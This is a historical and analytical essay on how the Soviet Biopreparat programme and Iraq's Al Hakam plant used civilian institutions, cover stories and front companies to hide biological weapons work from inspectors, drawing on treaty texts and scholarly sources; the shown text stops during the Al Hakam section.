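# Civilian Institutions as Cover for Prohibited Research: Biopreparat, Al Hakam, Project Coast and the Question of AI Coding Assistants

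## How a civilian institution can hide banned research

Several governments have run banned weapons programmes inside civilian institutions, including drug institutes, feed and pesticide factories, private laboratories and nuclear research centres. The best-documented programmes, in the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa, all involved biological weapons, which are microbes or toxins that a state prepares to cause disease or death. Such programmes matter to arms control because an inspector finds equipment with a lawful use, staff qualified for lawful work and often lawful products, and has to judge whether the site also does banned work. An inspector at a company that sells AI coding assistants would face a similar task if governments ever banned work on autonomous AI agents.

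The usual example is the fermenter, a closed vessel in which microbes or cells grow under controlled conditions. Drug companies use fermenters to make vaccines, and other firms use them to make animal feed. In *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, Smithson (2025) adds dairy products, alcoholic drinks, solvents and biofuels, and notes that the same equipment could produce a biological agent. Smithson, who has visited 16 Soviet weapons facilities, also writes that satellite images reveal very little about such buildings, and that peaceful and military work are hardly easier to tell apart from inside. A fermenter shows that its owner can grow something, but establishing what the owner grows, and for whom, requires evidence from records, purchases, samples and people.

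Specialists call equipment, materials or skills of this kind dual use, because they can serve both permitted and prohibited purposes. The term applies regardless of how anyone actually uses them. Civilian cover is a lawful civilian activity used to explain the buildings, equipment, staff or money of a hidden programme. A cover story (the Soviet term was "legend") is what an institution tells outsiders or its own staff about its purpose. A front company is a firm that looks independent but that a hidden sponsor owns, funds or directs.

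Banned research is harder to expose behind a civilian institution than behind a cover story alone, because the institution has products, wages and customers, and most of what an inspector checks will turn out to be true. The Soviet explanation for the Sverdlovsk outbreak lacked this support. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military compound there and killed dozens of people downwind. A district epidemiologist then told hospital doctors that contaminated meat was the cause, but there was no meat business to support that explanation and, as Smithson recounts, the symptoms the doctors saw did not match it.

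Inspectors faced the same difficulty after the First World War, when the Treaty of Versailles restricted arms manufacture in Germany. The Allies had to check about 7,000 factories, many of which could make both military and commercial goods. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the episode in *Dual Use Deception*, drawing on the work of the historian Richard Shuster. The inspectors had orders to separate general-use machinery from machinery meant especially for war material, such as lathes for gun barrels, but many machines served both purposes. The firm Rheinmetall produced artillery under the guise of railway work. The Allies could not simply close the factories, because Germany argued that it needed them to pay reparations.

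### Three arrangements

Biopreparat, the Soviet programme inside the pharmaceutical industry, is an example of a real institution with a hidden part. Many of its facilities made drugs and veterinary products for sale at home and abroad. The undeclared nuclear experiments in Iran and South Korea are also examples, because they were part of larger programmes of lawful research.

Iraq gave its weapons plant at Al Hakam a civilian business as cover, producing animal feed and pesticide. It had already used a civilian name for a similar purpose in its chemical weapons programme, whose main site, at Al Muthanna, was called the State Establishment for Pesticide Production. For Project Coast, South Africa's military created new laboratories that were private companies on paper.

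Real programmes mix these forms, so the labels are only a rough guide to where to look. In a genuine civilian institution, civilian work accounts for most of the staff and budget, and the dispute is about the rest. A weapons plant with a business added later was designed for weapons work, so its operators must explain features that the business would never have needed. In a private firm with a military founder, the laboratory may look ordinary, but the ownership and customer list look unusual.

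### A ban that depends on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons* by UNRCPD, a United Nations regional disarmament centre. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of biological weapons, and the BWC extends the ban to their development, production and possession. *Biological Weapons Convention* by UNODA, the UN disarmament office, describes the BWC as the first multilateral treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, and counts 189 member states.

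Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins whenever their type or amount has "no justification" in medicine, protection or other peaceful work. It does not list forbidden microbes or machines. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that the ban is not absolute. A state may keep a dangerous pathogen to test a vaccine, but only as much as that work justifies. Type and quantity become the evidence for purpose, so anyone applying the article has to know how much material a given line of peaceful work needs.

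Article I also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed for hostile use. The ICRC overview describes a dispute over one state's reservation, which claimed the right to decide for itself what this clause covers. The United States objected that an item's design determines whether the clause applies. It argued that the clause covers an item if the design leaves no other use, or if the makers intended the item to be capable of the prohibited use. According to the overview, few items would meet these criteria, and an ordinary commercial fermenter is surely not among them.

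Bijl, Cürük and Ding argue in *The INTENT Framework* that the purpose test covers techniques nobody had thought of in 1972, such as gene editing, because the treaty is not tied to a particular technology. They also point out that intent is hard to prove and that states can disagree about what counts as a biological weapon. When Cuba accused the United States in 1996 of having spread a crop pest from an aircraft, Denmark and the Netherlands held that the convention did not cover insects.

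The BWC also has no inspectorate. Two examples of inspectorates are UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that inspected Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Security Council made UNSCOM's inspections a condition of the ceasefire, so Iraq had to open its biological, chemical and missile sites, including those it had not declared. The IAEA mostly works by agreement. A state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and the agency checks that none of the material goes to weapons.

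Efforts to give the BWC something comparable began in the early 1990s and collapsed in 2001. The member states set up a new working group in 2022. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), published by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that the group still had compliance and verification on its agenda after its August 2026 session, with five negotiating days left before it must report to a review conference in 2027.

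Bijl and colleagues propose a way to assess facilities without having to prove intent. Assessors would grade a facility on technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency, average the grades, and place it in one of four tiers, the worst of which could trigger a formal investigation. Diplomats would not have to make an outright accusation, but it is less clear that the scheme would find a hidden programme. Assessors would infer danger from missing safeguards and secretive habits, and a careless university laboratory may show more of both than a disciplined state institute with a respectable civilian side. Bijl and colleagues concede that their scheme can blur the line between accidental failures and deliberate violations.

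### What an inspection costs in secrets

Vaynman and Volpe, two political scientists, use two properties of a technology to explain why states accepted inspectors in nuclear plants but refused them in biological ones. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the technology's prohibited use from its permitted one. It depends on the physical object, how much the civilian and military routes of development overlap, where and how states deploy the finished product, and how quickly someone could convert it from one use to the other. Inspectors need closer access when distinguishability is lower. Integration is how far the technology reaches into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. As it increases, inspectors will see more secrets unrelated to the inspection.

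States can still reach an agreement when a technology has only one of these properties. If the prohibited use is easy to recognise, they can monitor it from a distance and keep their secrets. If the technology has few uses, they can let inspectors come close, since there is little else to see. Agreement is harder when the prohibited use is hard to distinguish from permitted ones and the technology is used everywhere, because only intrusive inspection could detect a violation, and it would reveal too much else. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the dead zone. They tested the idea on 24 military technologies and found the following pattern.

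| Prohibited use | Reach of the technology | Examples | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to recognise | Narrow | Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Limits, at first without on-site inspection |
| Hard to recognise | Narrow | Nuclear technology | Limits with intrusive inspection |
| Easy to recognise | Wide | Warships, combat aircraft | Limits, with distant or tightly restricted monitoring |
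| Hard to recognise | Wide | Drones, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology | Almost nothing; the BWC is the exception |

Long-range missiles, unlike biotechnology, became distinguishable from their civilian counterparts. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on these missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets then shared boosters and launch sites, so the United States asked to inspect both, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the armed forces had moved their missiles into hardened silos, which had no civilian use, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. American analysts could now tell the two apart, and American negotiators stopped asking for inspections. Long-range rockets also had only a few uses, so even close inspection would have revealed little about the rest of Soviet or American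 power.

In biotechnology, there is no such visible point at which civilian and weapons work diverge. The same pathogen can be used in a medical study, a public-health laboratory or a weapon, and the equipment for all three overlaps. Vaynman and Volpe quote Gregory Koblentz, a scholar of biological weapons, on how a state can place its weapons work in civilian establishments which "appear to be, or actually are," engaged in lawful drug or medical research. Because the civilian research may be real, an inspector who proves that it is genuine has not ruled out weapons work. To go further, the inspector must look at production methods that a drug company guards from its competitors, or at defensive research that an enemy could exploit.

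The theory fits the history of the BWC only in part, and the paper rates its own evidence in this case as moderate. The theory predicts no treaty in a pure dead zone. The paper explains the exception by politics: the United States had already decided to give up its biological weapons, saw little military value in them, and assumed that the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat. That assumption was wrong, as Biopreparat showed.

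The dates also weaken Vaynman and Volpe's argument. They treat biotechnology as widely integrated from 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA, but by their own account commercial interest in genetic engineering grew only after a technique developed in 1973, a year after the BWC opened for signature. Industrial secrets are therefore unlikely to have mattered as much in 1972 as they did when the later talks broke down. Soviet hostility to on-site inspection and American indifference probably explain the original omission better. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, likewise attributes the failure of the later protocol mainly to ordinary political disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls, which the technology made harder to settle.

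Chemical weapons support the same conclusion. Vaynman and Volpe rate chemical technology the same as biotechnology, since its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is widespread in civilian industry. But the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 includes intrusive inspection. They reply that the chemical industry was mature, heavily regulated and had few secrets worth stealing, while biotechnology firms had many. This is plausible, but it means that the value of the secrets at a given time matters at least as much as how widespread the technology is.

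Finally, biological inspections are very demanding but not impossible. UNSCOM uncovered a biological programme among Iraq's dual-use sites, and Smithson takes this to refute the common belief that such inspections cannot work. That is a fair point about technique. The case is weaker evidence that inspections would work under a treaty, because Iraq had lost a war and could not refuse inspectors to protect its secrets, whereas a state negotiating a treaty can.

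### Five questions for every case

Distinguishability and integration describe technologies, so judging a single institute or factory requires narrower questions. The first is how real the civilian work was. A plant that has sold medicines for years is harder to challenge than one whose products exist mainly on paper. The next is how much of the site the civilian work explained. It may explain the fermenters but not the guards or the budget.

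Employees who believe the cover story will repeat it sincerely to any visitor, but those who know the truth may one day defect. Discrepancies often show up in a material balance, in which inspectors compare what a site received with what its declared work could have consumed. A gap needs an explanation, though the explanation may be innocent.

The fifth question is whether inspectors, a defector, an accident or a change of government exposed the programme. Answering it takes some caution, because a detail that looks damning in hindsight may have convinced nobody at the time, and lawful sites have unusual features too.

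## Biopreparat: a Soviet weapons programme inside the pharmaceutical industry

Biopreparat was a Soviet state agency for medicines and other microbiological products. From the early 1970s until 1992 it also developed biological weapons for the Ministry of Defence, in institutes and factories that looked civilian and often did civilian work.

The Soviet documents are still secret, so historians depend on people who took part. Two arms-control scholars, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, interviewed former Biopreparat scientists over about ten years for a history published in 2012. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) draws on the same interviews to explain why the Soviet government began the programme.

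Two insiders wrote memoirs. Igor Domaradskij ran two public-health institutes before he became a senior official at Biopreparat. Kanatjan Alibekov, an army doctor who became known as Ken Alibek after he moved to the United States, was the agency's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) tells his story. Zilinskas (2006) writes in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* that nobody from the Defence Ministry had given a truthful account of its own laboratories, although he considers that side of the programme the larger and more important. Outsiders therefore know more about the part that the state hid in civilian institutions than about the military part.

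### Two edicts

The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but Domaradskij recalled that by the late 1960s the work produced so little that the military command considered closing it down. According to Zilinskas, this was because most senior officers believed that nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary, and because Soviet biology was backward. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Stalin and Khrushchev to suppress genetics, and few Soviet microbiologists understood the techniques for altering genes that Western laboratories were developing.

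Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who rose quickly in both the Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party, wanted the state to pay for catching up. He presented genetic engineering to the leadership as a source of new weapons and argued that the Americans would probably use it that way too. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support," though Zilinskas warns that the remark may be apocryphal. Several former colleagues said that weapons did not interest him. His ally in the Defence Ministry was General Yefim Smirnov, a physician who had run the army's biological programme since the 1950s and believed in it.

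The Soviet leadership agreed, and in a top-secret edict of 1971 it gave military biotechnology high priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. In 1974 it issued another edict promoting biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry.

After 1974 the state had a civilian reason for nearly everything the weapons programme required. A government that wants better antibiotics and crop treatments will naturally build microbiology institutes, recruit young biologists and buy laboratory equipment abroad. Zilinskas traces Biopreparat's cover story to the large Soviet industry that already used microbes to make drugs, dietary supplements and protein.

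Ovchinnikov and his colleagues wanted modern biology for its own sake, and the 1974 edict let civilian institutes share in the new techniques, so the leadership did not necessarily write it as a disguise. These scientists saw the weapons work as a way to fund their biology, which the army used to hide the weapons. Many people inside the system could therefore sincerely describe its civilian purpose to a visitor.

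The sources disagree about when Biopreparat began. Alibek and Handelman date both a secret decree by Leonid Brezhnev and the agency's founding to 1973, while other accounts give 1974. Zilinskas quotes a director of Ovchinnikov's old institute who also mentions a 1973 decree, followed by others in 1981 and 1985, and describes their subject as "biosecurity". The dates may mark successive steps from a decision in principle to a working agency, but nobody can check this while the decrees remain secret.

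The programme to develop weapons against people was codenamed Ferment, the Russian word for "enzyme", which is why Alibek calls it the Enzyme project. Ekology, a parallel programme under the Ministry of Agriculture, developed weapons against livestock and crops.

### The agency and its civilian work

Biopreparat formally belonged to Glavmikrobioprom, the government's main administration for the microbiological industry, which later became a ministry, but in practice it answered to the Fifteenth Directorate of the Ministry of Defence, which Smirnov headed until 1985. Biopreparat's staff called the Defence Ministry "the Customer".

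Biopreparat's main bacteriological institute was at Obolensk, south of Moscow. Vector, a large compound near Novosibirsk in Siberia, worked on viruses. The Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations in Leningrad developed techniques and equipment, and the plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could make agents in bulk. Alibek and Handelman count about forty facilities in fifteen cities and some 30,000 employees, half of the 60,000 they believe worked in the whole Soviet programme in the late 1980s. Other estimates of Biopreparat's staff go up to 40,000. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group in Washington, counts only 1,000 to 2,000 experts on deadly pathogens, at most about one employee in fifteen.

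Nobody seems to have measured how much of Biopreparat's total work was civilian. Alibek says that about a dozen of the forty facilities did nothing but offensive work and that many others mixed civilian and military tasks. At Biomash, an equipment institute where he took a second post at the end of 1990, 40 per cent of the output went to hospitals and civilian medical laboratories. These figures come from one man's memory, but they suggest that Biopreparat had real civilian customers.

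Some plants did civilian work in peacetime but could make weapons in a war. The compound at Omutninsk, in the forests near Kirov, had made biological pesticides since the 1960s. The Fifteenth Directorate enlarged it so that it could switch to weapons in wartime, and Biopreparat later turned it into a centre for weapons production and training. An online encyclopedia article, *Biopreparat*, traces such arrangements to a party and government decree of 2 August 1958. If that date is right, the Soviet Union was building dual-use plants long before any treaty gave it a reason to hide them. Reserve plants are hard for inspectors to identify because their civilian output can be entirely genuine. The evidence of their military purpose is in mobilisation plans and in capacity that the civilian business does not need.

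Alibek and Handelman describe how ordinary Omutninsk looked when Alibek arrived in 1975. More than ten thousand people lived and worked there. Lorries came and went, schoolchildren played in one part of the compound, and the guards at the front gate never wore uniforms. Alibek's new commander scolded him on his first night for arriving in uniform. Trainees first learned laboratory techniques and then moved to the pesticide works, where the regular workers took them for graduates who had never done manual work and made them scrub floors. These workers did not know what the training was for.

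### Who heard which story

The state told different people different things about the work, depending on how close they came to it.

| Audience | What they heard |
|---|---|
| Foreign governments | The Soviet Union had never had an offensive programme |
| People living near a plant | It made pesticides or other ordinary products |
| Local officials who asked questions | The institute did secret research on biological defence |
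| Most scientists and technicians | Their own task was peaceful or defensive, such as work on a vaccine |
| Newly recruited officers | The research was defensive, and the Americans were cheating |
| Staff with special clearance | The work was for weapons |

In June 1975 the Soviet representative told the United Nations disarmament conference that his country had ratified the BWC. He said there were no stockpiles to destroy because there had never been a biological weapons programme.

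For local officials, Biopreparat's cover story for Ferment was a second secret programme, which was real. In this programme, known to its members as Problem 5, institutes of the Ministry of Health developed defences against biological attack. Many belonged to the anti-plague system, a network that protected the country from dangerous infections. A former Biopreparat scientist told Zilinskas that a provincial official who became curious about a local institute would hear that its research was defensive and therefore secret. This answer explained the dangerous microbes and the guards, gave the official a reason to stop asking, and described work that the BWC allows.

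Ferment scientists at Biopreparat knew about Problem 5, but Problem 5 scientists, with the possible exception of some institute directors, knew nothing of Ferment, even though they contributed to it. Anti-plague researchers had orders to report any unusually virulent strain they found in the field to Biopreparat and the Defence Ministry. Zilinskas writes that from 1983 to 1990 the anti-plague institute in Volgograd supplied microbes and methods to two Biopreparat institutes, one of which developed weapons from them. In 1987 the Soviet government named the Volgograd institute in a declaration to the United Nations intended to build confidence in the BWC. The institute did belong to the defence programme, so the entry was accurate but incomplete.

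Domaradskij's memoir describes an earlier plan to use a public health institution for weapons work. In the 1960s, when he directed the anti-plague institute in Rostov, the authorities planned to make it a test site for biological warfare. A Czech medical equipment company worked on an aerosol chamber until 1969, when the Ministry of Health cancelled the contract because of the cost.

Officers who joined Biopreparat heard something closer to the truth. Alibek and Handelman recount Alibek's interview with a KGB officer at Omutninsk. The forms he signed described the research as defensive. The officer then told him that the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, but that the Americans had signed it too and were lying. The conversation took five minutes, and Alibek says no official ever raised the ethics of the work with him again.

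The officer admitted that there was a ban and gave the recruit a reason to break it, so he was no longer really telling a cover story. All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had received similar KGB briefings, and some had thought the claims tendentious. Zilinskas argues that senior intelligence officers, who saw the raw reports, must have known that the United States had given up its biological weapons, but may not have told anyone below them. Others believed that the Americans had merely moved the work into companies and universities.

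The trainees at Omutninsk had doubts about their work, but none of them left. They argued about it over drinks in the town's only restaurant, and one of them, a doctor, asked Alibek how doctors could do such things. Alibek persuaded his father, a wounded veteran, to ask the defence minister for a transfer, but the minister politely refused.

Full access to the programme required what insiders called F clearance. The programme was classified more highly than nuclear weapons. Zilinskas attributes this to its illegality, since a government can admit to having nuclear weapons without admitting to a breach of a treaty. Biopreparat's managers knew what they were making, but not how the political and military leadership had decided to make it or planned to use it.

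### How far to trust Alibek

That last limit applies to Alibek himself. He describes a 1988 meeting at which General Staff officers discussed loading disease agents onto long-range missiles. Zilinskas writes that none of the former scientists he interviewed had the clearance to know the army's plans for using the weapons, and he treats what they said about them as educated conjecture. The meeting may have taken place as Alibek describes, but it does not establish what the General Staff finally planned.

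Alibek and Zilinskas also disagree on some facts. According to Alibek, Smirnov took over the Fifteenth Directorate in the 1950s. Zilinskas says that Smirnov headed the Seventh Directorate at that time, and that the General Staff created the Fifteenth in the early 1970s to run the new programme. They also describe the final years differently. Zilinskas reports that Mikhail Gorbachev approved a gradual reduction in 1987 and that Biopreparat's funding fell. Alibek recalls that in 1990 he still had authority to spend the equivalent of $200 million, including $70 million for new buildings. Both may be right, since a shrinking programme could still have been very large.

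Alibek also wrote *Biohazard* to persuade Americans that their defences against biological attack were dangerously weak, which gave him a motive to stress the power of Soviet weapons. He is most useful on what he did himself, such as running laboratories and receiving foreign visitors. Historians have better reason to doubt him on decisions made above his rank or before his time.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

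The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk in April 1979 gave the outside world its first strong reason for suspicion. The site belonged to the Defence Ministry, although some accounts assign it to Biopreparat. The ministry had taken over an infantry school in the city and told outsiders that the site was for research on military hygiene. Zilinskas writes that the institute there, inside Military Compound 19, mainly produced pathogens for weapons. After the accident the ministry closed the production plant and moved its work to Stepnogorsk, so bulk production passed from an army compound to a nominally civilian agency.

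Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat for years. In 1988 three of them visited the United States at the invitation of the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and argued that it had been natural. One was Petr Burgasov, who spoke as a public-health authority. He had been the country's chief sanitary physician and, according to Zilinskas, a deputy head of its biological defence programme.

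Western governments could not check the story on site because the BWC provided no inspectors. Even a full explanation of Sverdlovsk would have confirmed only that the Soviet Union was making biological weapons at an army institute. It would not have exposed Obolensk, Vector or any link to the drug industry.

### A defector and a guided tour

In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of Biopreparat's Leningrad institute, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris during a visit to France. Zilinskas dates his defection to March, while the encyclopedia article *Biopreparat* dates it to October. British officials flew him to England and questioned him over several years, and the public did not learn his name until 1994. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the Soviet effort was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

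In October 1990 Biopreparat learned that the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had agreed to visit one another's suspected biological sites. According to Alibek and Handelman's account from the Soviet side, the Defence Ministry refused to take part. One of its generals told Alibek he could show what he liked at Biopreparat, but "no foreigner is getting into our military sites." Biopreparat's head, General Kalinin, volunteered his agency as host and asked Alibek to choose which installations to expose to the visitors.

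Alibek kept the delegation away from Stepnogorsk and Omutninsk, where the large fermenters would have revealed the plants' purpose. He chose Obolensk, Vector, the Leningrad institute and a small immunology institute at Lyubuchany for the visit. The visitors were sure to ask for Leningrad because of Pasechnik, and the staff there had already removed most of the evidence. The delegation would therefore see mainly research institutes, where small amounts of a dangerous microbe are easy to justify. Production plants would have raised the question of quantity, which is part of the test in Article I of the BWC for whether holding an agent is permitted.

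Fifteen American and British visitors arrived in January 1991. Their hosts had told the bus driver to drive slowly and told the institute directors to stock up on vodka and cognac. At Lyubuchany, where there was little to hide, the director lectured for most of the morning and then served a long lunch.

At Obolensk the director told the visitors that they could go anywhere, but that he might have to quarantine them for up to two weeks if they entered certain laboratories. The visitors hesitated because they did not know that the staff had disinfected the whole site beforehand and that they could have entered safely without protective clothing. Then Christopher Davis, who led the British group, produced a map and pointed to a large building. Alibek assumed the map came from satellite photographs, since Pasechnik could not have known about the explosive test chamber inside the building.

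In that building Davis came to a locked door. His guide, a senior scientist, spent some time looking for a key and then said the light bulb had failed. When Davis took out a torch, the guide tried to grab it. After an argument Davis went in with his torch and saw dents and pits in the wall near the door, which he thought were the marks of explosions. The guide said workmen had made them with hammers while fitting the door.

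The story about hammers was a mistake even from the Soviet point of view. The hosts had agreed to say that the institute set off explosives to study how aerosols spread, so that it could protect soldiers. That was a better answer because such tests might have been lawful, and inspecting the wall could not have disproved the claim. The story about hammers was implausible, so Davis learned more from it than from the marks.

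At Vector the visitors saw fermenters that Alibek thought were larger than any a Western drug company would use to make vaccines. The hosts kept the visitors on the ground floor, below the laboratories that worked on smallpox and other dangerous viruses. When the visitors asked to take air samples and smears, Alibek replied that he had no instructions to let samples leave the country, but that he could ask Moscow if they were willing to wait. They did not pursue the request. He had feared that they would bring equipment to detect viral DNA, which would have revealed the smallpox work, but they had none. In Leningrad they stopped at a milling machine that had been too heavy to remove, and the deputy director told them it was for grinding salt.

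Davis told Alibek over dinner at Obolensk that the visitors did not believe a word of what they had been told. Two weeks after they left, Biopreparat reported to its superiors that the delegation had grown suspicious but could prove nothing. Both statements seem fair. The visitors had seen blast marks and oversized fermenters and had met with a good deal of evasion, but defence or vaccine work could have explained each thing they saw. They would have needed samples, production records or free choice of where to go to rule those explanations out, and the loose terms of the visit guaranteed none of these.

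Alibek's account of the tour is vivid, but he wrote it years later, and its dates are inconsistent. He says the visit began on Monday 15 January, but that date was a Tuesday. He also says the Gulf War began the day before the farewell dinner. The first air raids were on 17 January, and two days at each of four sites would put the dinner several days after that. The dialogue is best treated as reconstruction. The main events are more credible, because Alibek was confessing to deceptions he had managed himself.

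### Admission and denial

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. Zilinskas writes that on 19 April 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the weapons programme had continued for about twenty years in violation of the BWC, and ordered its closure. The encyclopedia article *Soviet biological weapons program* dates his decree to 11 April and says it covered offensive research, experimental production lines and testing sites. Alibek emigrated the same year. He says he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of the programme, though they had already had access to Pasechnik's testimony for about three years.

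In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain signed a trilateral statement in which Russia promised access to its biological weapons facilities. Over the next several years Russia dismantled Biopreparat's facilities or converted them to peaceful research and drug production, and demolition crews pulled down the production plant at Stepnogorsk, by then in independent Kazakhstan. But the Defence Ministry kept its own biological institutes, the other half of the old programme, running, and Zilinskas writes that they remain as secret as they were in Soviet times. He fears they could support a new weapons programme, though he concedes that outsiders cannot know what they do.

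Russia later withdrew the admission. After Vladimir Putin became acting president in 1999, officials again said that the Soviet Union had only ever done the defensive research that the BWC allows. Biopreparat had once told provincial officials much the same about its institutes. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a notice of the 2012 history, quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as saying that Russia has made it a crime to divulge information about the offensive programme. The lack of evidence therefore does little to support the denial, because people who could supply it risk prison.

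### Why the scale stayed hidden

About fifteen years passed between the edict of 1974 and Pasechnik's defection. Western governments were suspicious during that time, at least after Sverdlovsk, but they did not know how large the programme was or where to look for it.

Part of the reason is that the visible evidence had ordinary explanations. When Alibek helped to set up a laboratory at Berdsk, another Siberian plant, in 1976, he unpacked hundreds of boxes of new equipment from the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Czechoslovakia. The suppliers could see that the Soviet Union was buying fermenters and microscopes, as any country with a growing drug industry would. Judging by Davis's map, analysts had used satellite images to identify the right building at Obolensk, but someone still had to go inside with a torch to find out what was in it.

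Expectations probably also played a role, though this is harder to document. Washington saw little military use for biological weapons, and Soviet biology had a poor reputation after Lysenko, so an analyst could reasonably have doubted that Moscow would spend heavily on them. By contrast, Zilinskas describes how senior Americans in the late 1970s greatly feared Soviet superiority in chemical weapons. He considers this fear a success of Soviet deception. The Soviet military itself gave chemical weapons a minor role.

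Compartmentalisation within the Soviet state probably did the most to keep the programme hidden. In the early 1990s the American researcher John Hines and his colleagues interviewed former Soviet planners about military strategy from 1965 to 1985. Zilinskas found that neither of the two resulting volumes contains the words "biology" or "biological". Some of those planners must have known of Pasechnik's defection, so a few may have kept quiet. But if most had never heard of the programme, a Western spy in the General Staff could easily have missed it too, and a spy in a Biopreparat factory might have truthfully reported that it made pesticides.

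Pasechnik was useful because he directed an institute and knew what its work was for. Even he had never read the memorandum in which Ovchinnikov proposed the programme to the Central Committee. He knew of its contents only from friends at the Academy of Sciences.

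## Al Hakam: an Iraqi weapons plant presented as a feed and pesticide factory

Al Hakam was Iraq's main factory for biological weapons agents. Iraq began building it in 1988 to make weapons, and produced anthrax and botulinum toxin there from 1989 until January 1991. The plant began making animal feed and pesticide only afterwards, when UN inspectors were already visiting the country. Short descriptions often get this order wrong by calling it a feed factory that secretly made weapons. Unlike many Biopreparat plants, Al Hakam had no real customers while it worked on weapons.

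The fullest account is *The Biological Weapons Programme*, part of a compendium by UNMOVIC, the UN commission that succeeded UNSCOM. It draws on inspection reports, interviews, and Iraqi documents and declarations. Iraq changed its declarations several times and claimed to have destroyed its production records, so many of the figures depend on the memory of people who had earlier denied that the programme existed.

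### A weapons plant in the desert

General Hussein Kamel approved the site on 24 March 1988, and the plant's first name, Project 324, came from that date. He headed both the state security apparatus and the Military Industrialization Commission, which ran Iraq's arms industry. UNMOVIC suspected that planning had begun in 1987 or even 1986, partly because a purchase logbook has entries for Project 324 from 1987.

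Rehab Taha, who led the biological weapons group, and Nasser Hindawi, a prominent microbiologist, chose a plot about 60 kilometres south-west of Baghdad. They modelled the plant on Iraq's chemical weapons complex at Al Muthanna. The site measured three kilometres by six and had a fence and guard towers. Its main areas lay at least a kilometre apart to make them harder to hit from the air. In 1990 the staff painted the buildings khaki and added decoys for the cold stores.

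Foreign companies had largely designed and built Al Muthanna. Their presence exposed its purpose, and other countries then tightened their export controls. According to UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq*, Iraq learned from this and kept foreign companies away from Al Hakam. It also bought equipment in the names of other Iraqi organisations. The precautions worked, since the coalition did not bomb Al Hakam in the 1991 war, and no government later named it to the inspectors as a suspected site.

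The sources differ on when production began. UNMOVIC gives January 1989 for botulinum toxin and 1990 for anthrax, while *Al Hakam / Al Hakum*, a web page based on UNSCOM's reports, gives April and May 1989. UNMOVIC estimates that the plant made about half a million litres of unconcentrated agent. Its staff grew from about 25 to about 60 over these years. UNMOVIC also charts Iraq's declared monthly output from each production vessel. The chart lists only weapons agents and the harmless bacteria that stood in for them in tests, with no feed, vaccine or pesticide. An annual report from the plant supports the declaration for 1990, but UNMOVIC had no such document for 1989 or 1991.

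### What Iraq told its suppliers

Before 1991, Iraq gave foreign suppliers a civilian cover story that named a site other than Al Hakam. The story was about single-cell protein, an animal feed made of yeast or other microbes. Iraq had run a pilot plant for this feed at Al Taji, north of Baghdad, since the end of the 1970s, and Hindawi had directed research there. A supplier who looked into Iraq's interest in the feed would have found it genuine.

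In 1988 members of the weapons group went to Europe to buy three large fermenters. They told the manufacturer that the fermenters would be used to make single-cell protein at Latifiyah, part of a petrochemical complex near Al Hakam. A company representative toured the Latifiyah site with Taha and Hindawi in 1989. Iraq later explained that the building at Al Hakam had not been ready for the equipment. UNMOVIC accepts that Latifiyah was useful for testing the fermenters, but also calls it a convenient cover story that kept foreign technicians away from Al Hakam.

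Suppliers of sensitive equipment often ask for an end-user certificate, in which the buyer declares who will use the goods and where. *Al Hakam / Al Hakum* records UNSCOM's finding that Iraq falsified the certificate for a fermenter by naming another site and another organisation as its manager. Iraq also gave false information when it imported spare parts.

One of the buyers, the Arabian Trading Company, was a front company that belonged to the Military Industrialization Commission and apparently had a single employee. In October 1988 it invited bids for a large fermentation plant under the same reference number that Iraq's official purchasing office was using for the same kind of plant. UNMOVIC reports that UNSCOM obtained proof that the company took part in purchases for the weapons programme, and that Iraq denied all knowledge of it.

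The large fermenters never arrived, because the manufacturer could not get an export licence and cancelled the order at the end of 1989. By then Al Hakam had been making botulinum toxin for months with equipment from Iraq's own civilian institutions. In late 1988 Iraq had moved a vaccine production line there from a veterinary laboratory, along with pilot equipment from Al Taji. The laboratory's director knew which organisation was taking his machines, but not that they had gone to Al Hakam.

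These transfers were a better disguise than the false certificate. Iraq had bought the machines years earlier for vaccine and feed production, so the purchase records listed their original purpose accurately. An inspector would have had to check where each machine was now and whether its first owner could still do the work the machine was bought for.

### How the feed business began

After the war, the Security Council required Iraq to declare its banned weapons. Iraq's leaders decided to conceal the biological programme and declared in April 1991 that they had no biological weapons. In May they listed Al Hakam as a site that would later produce vaccines, single-cell protein or similar products.

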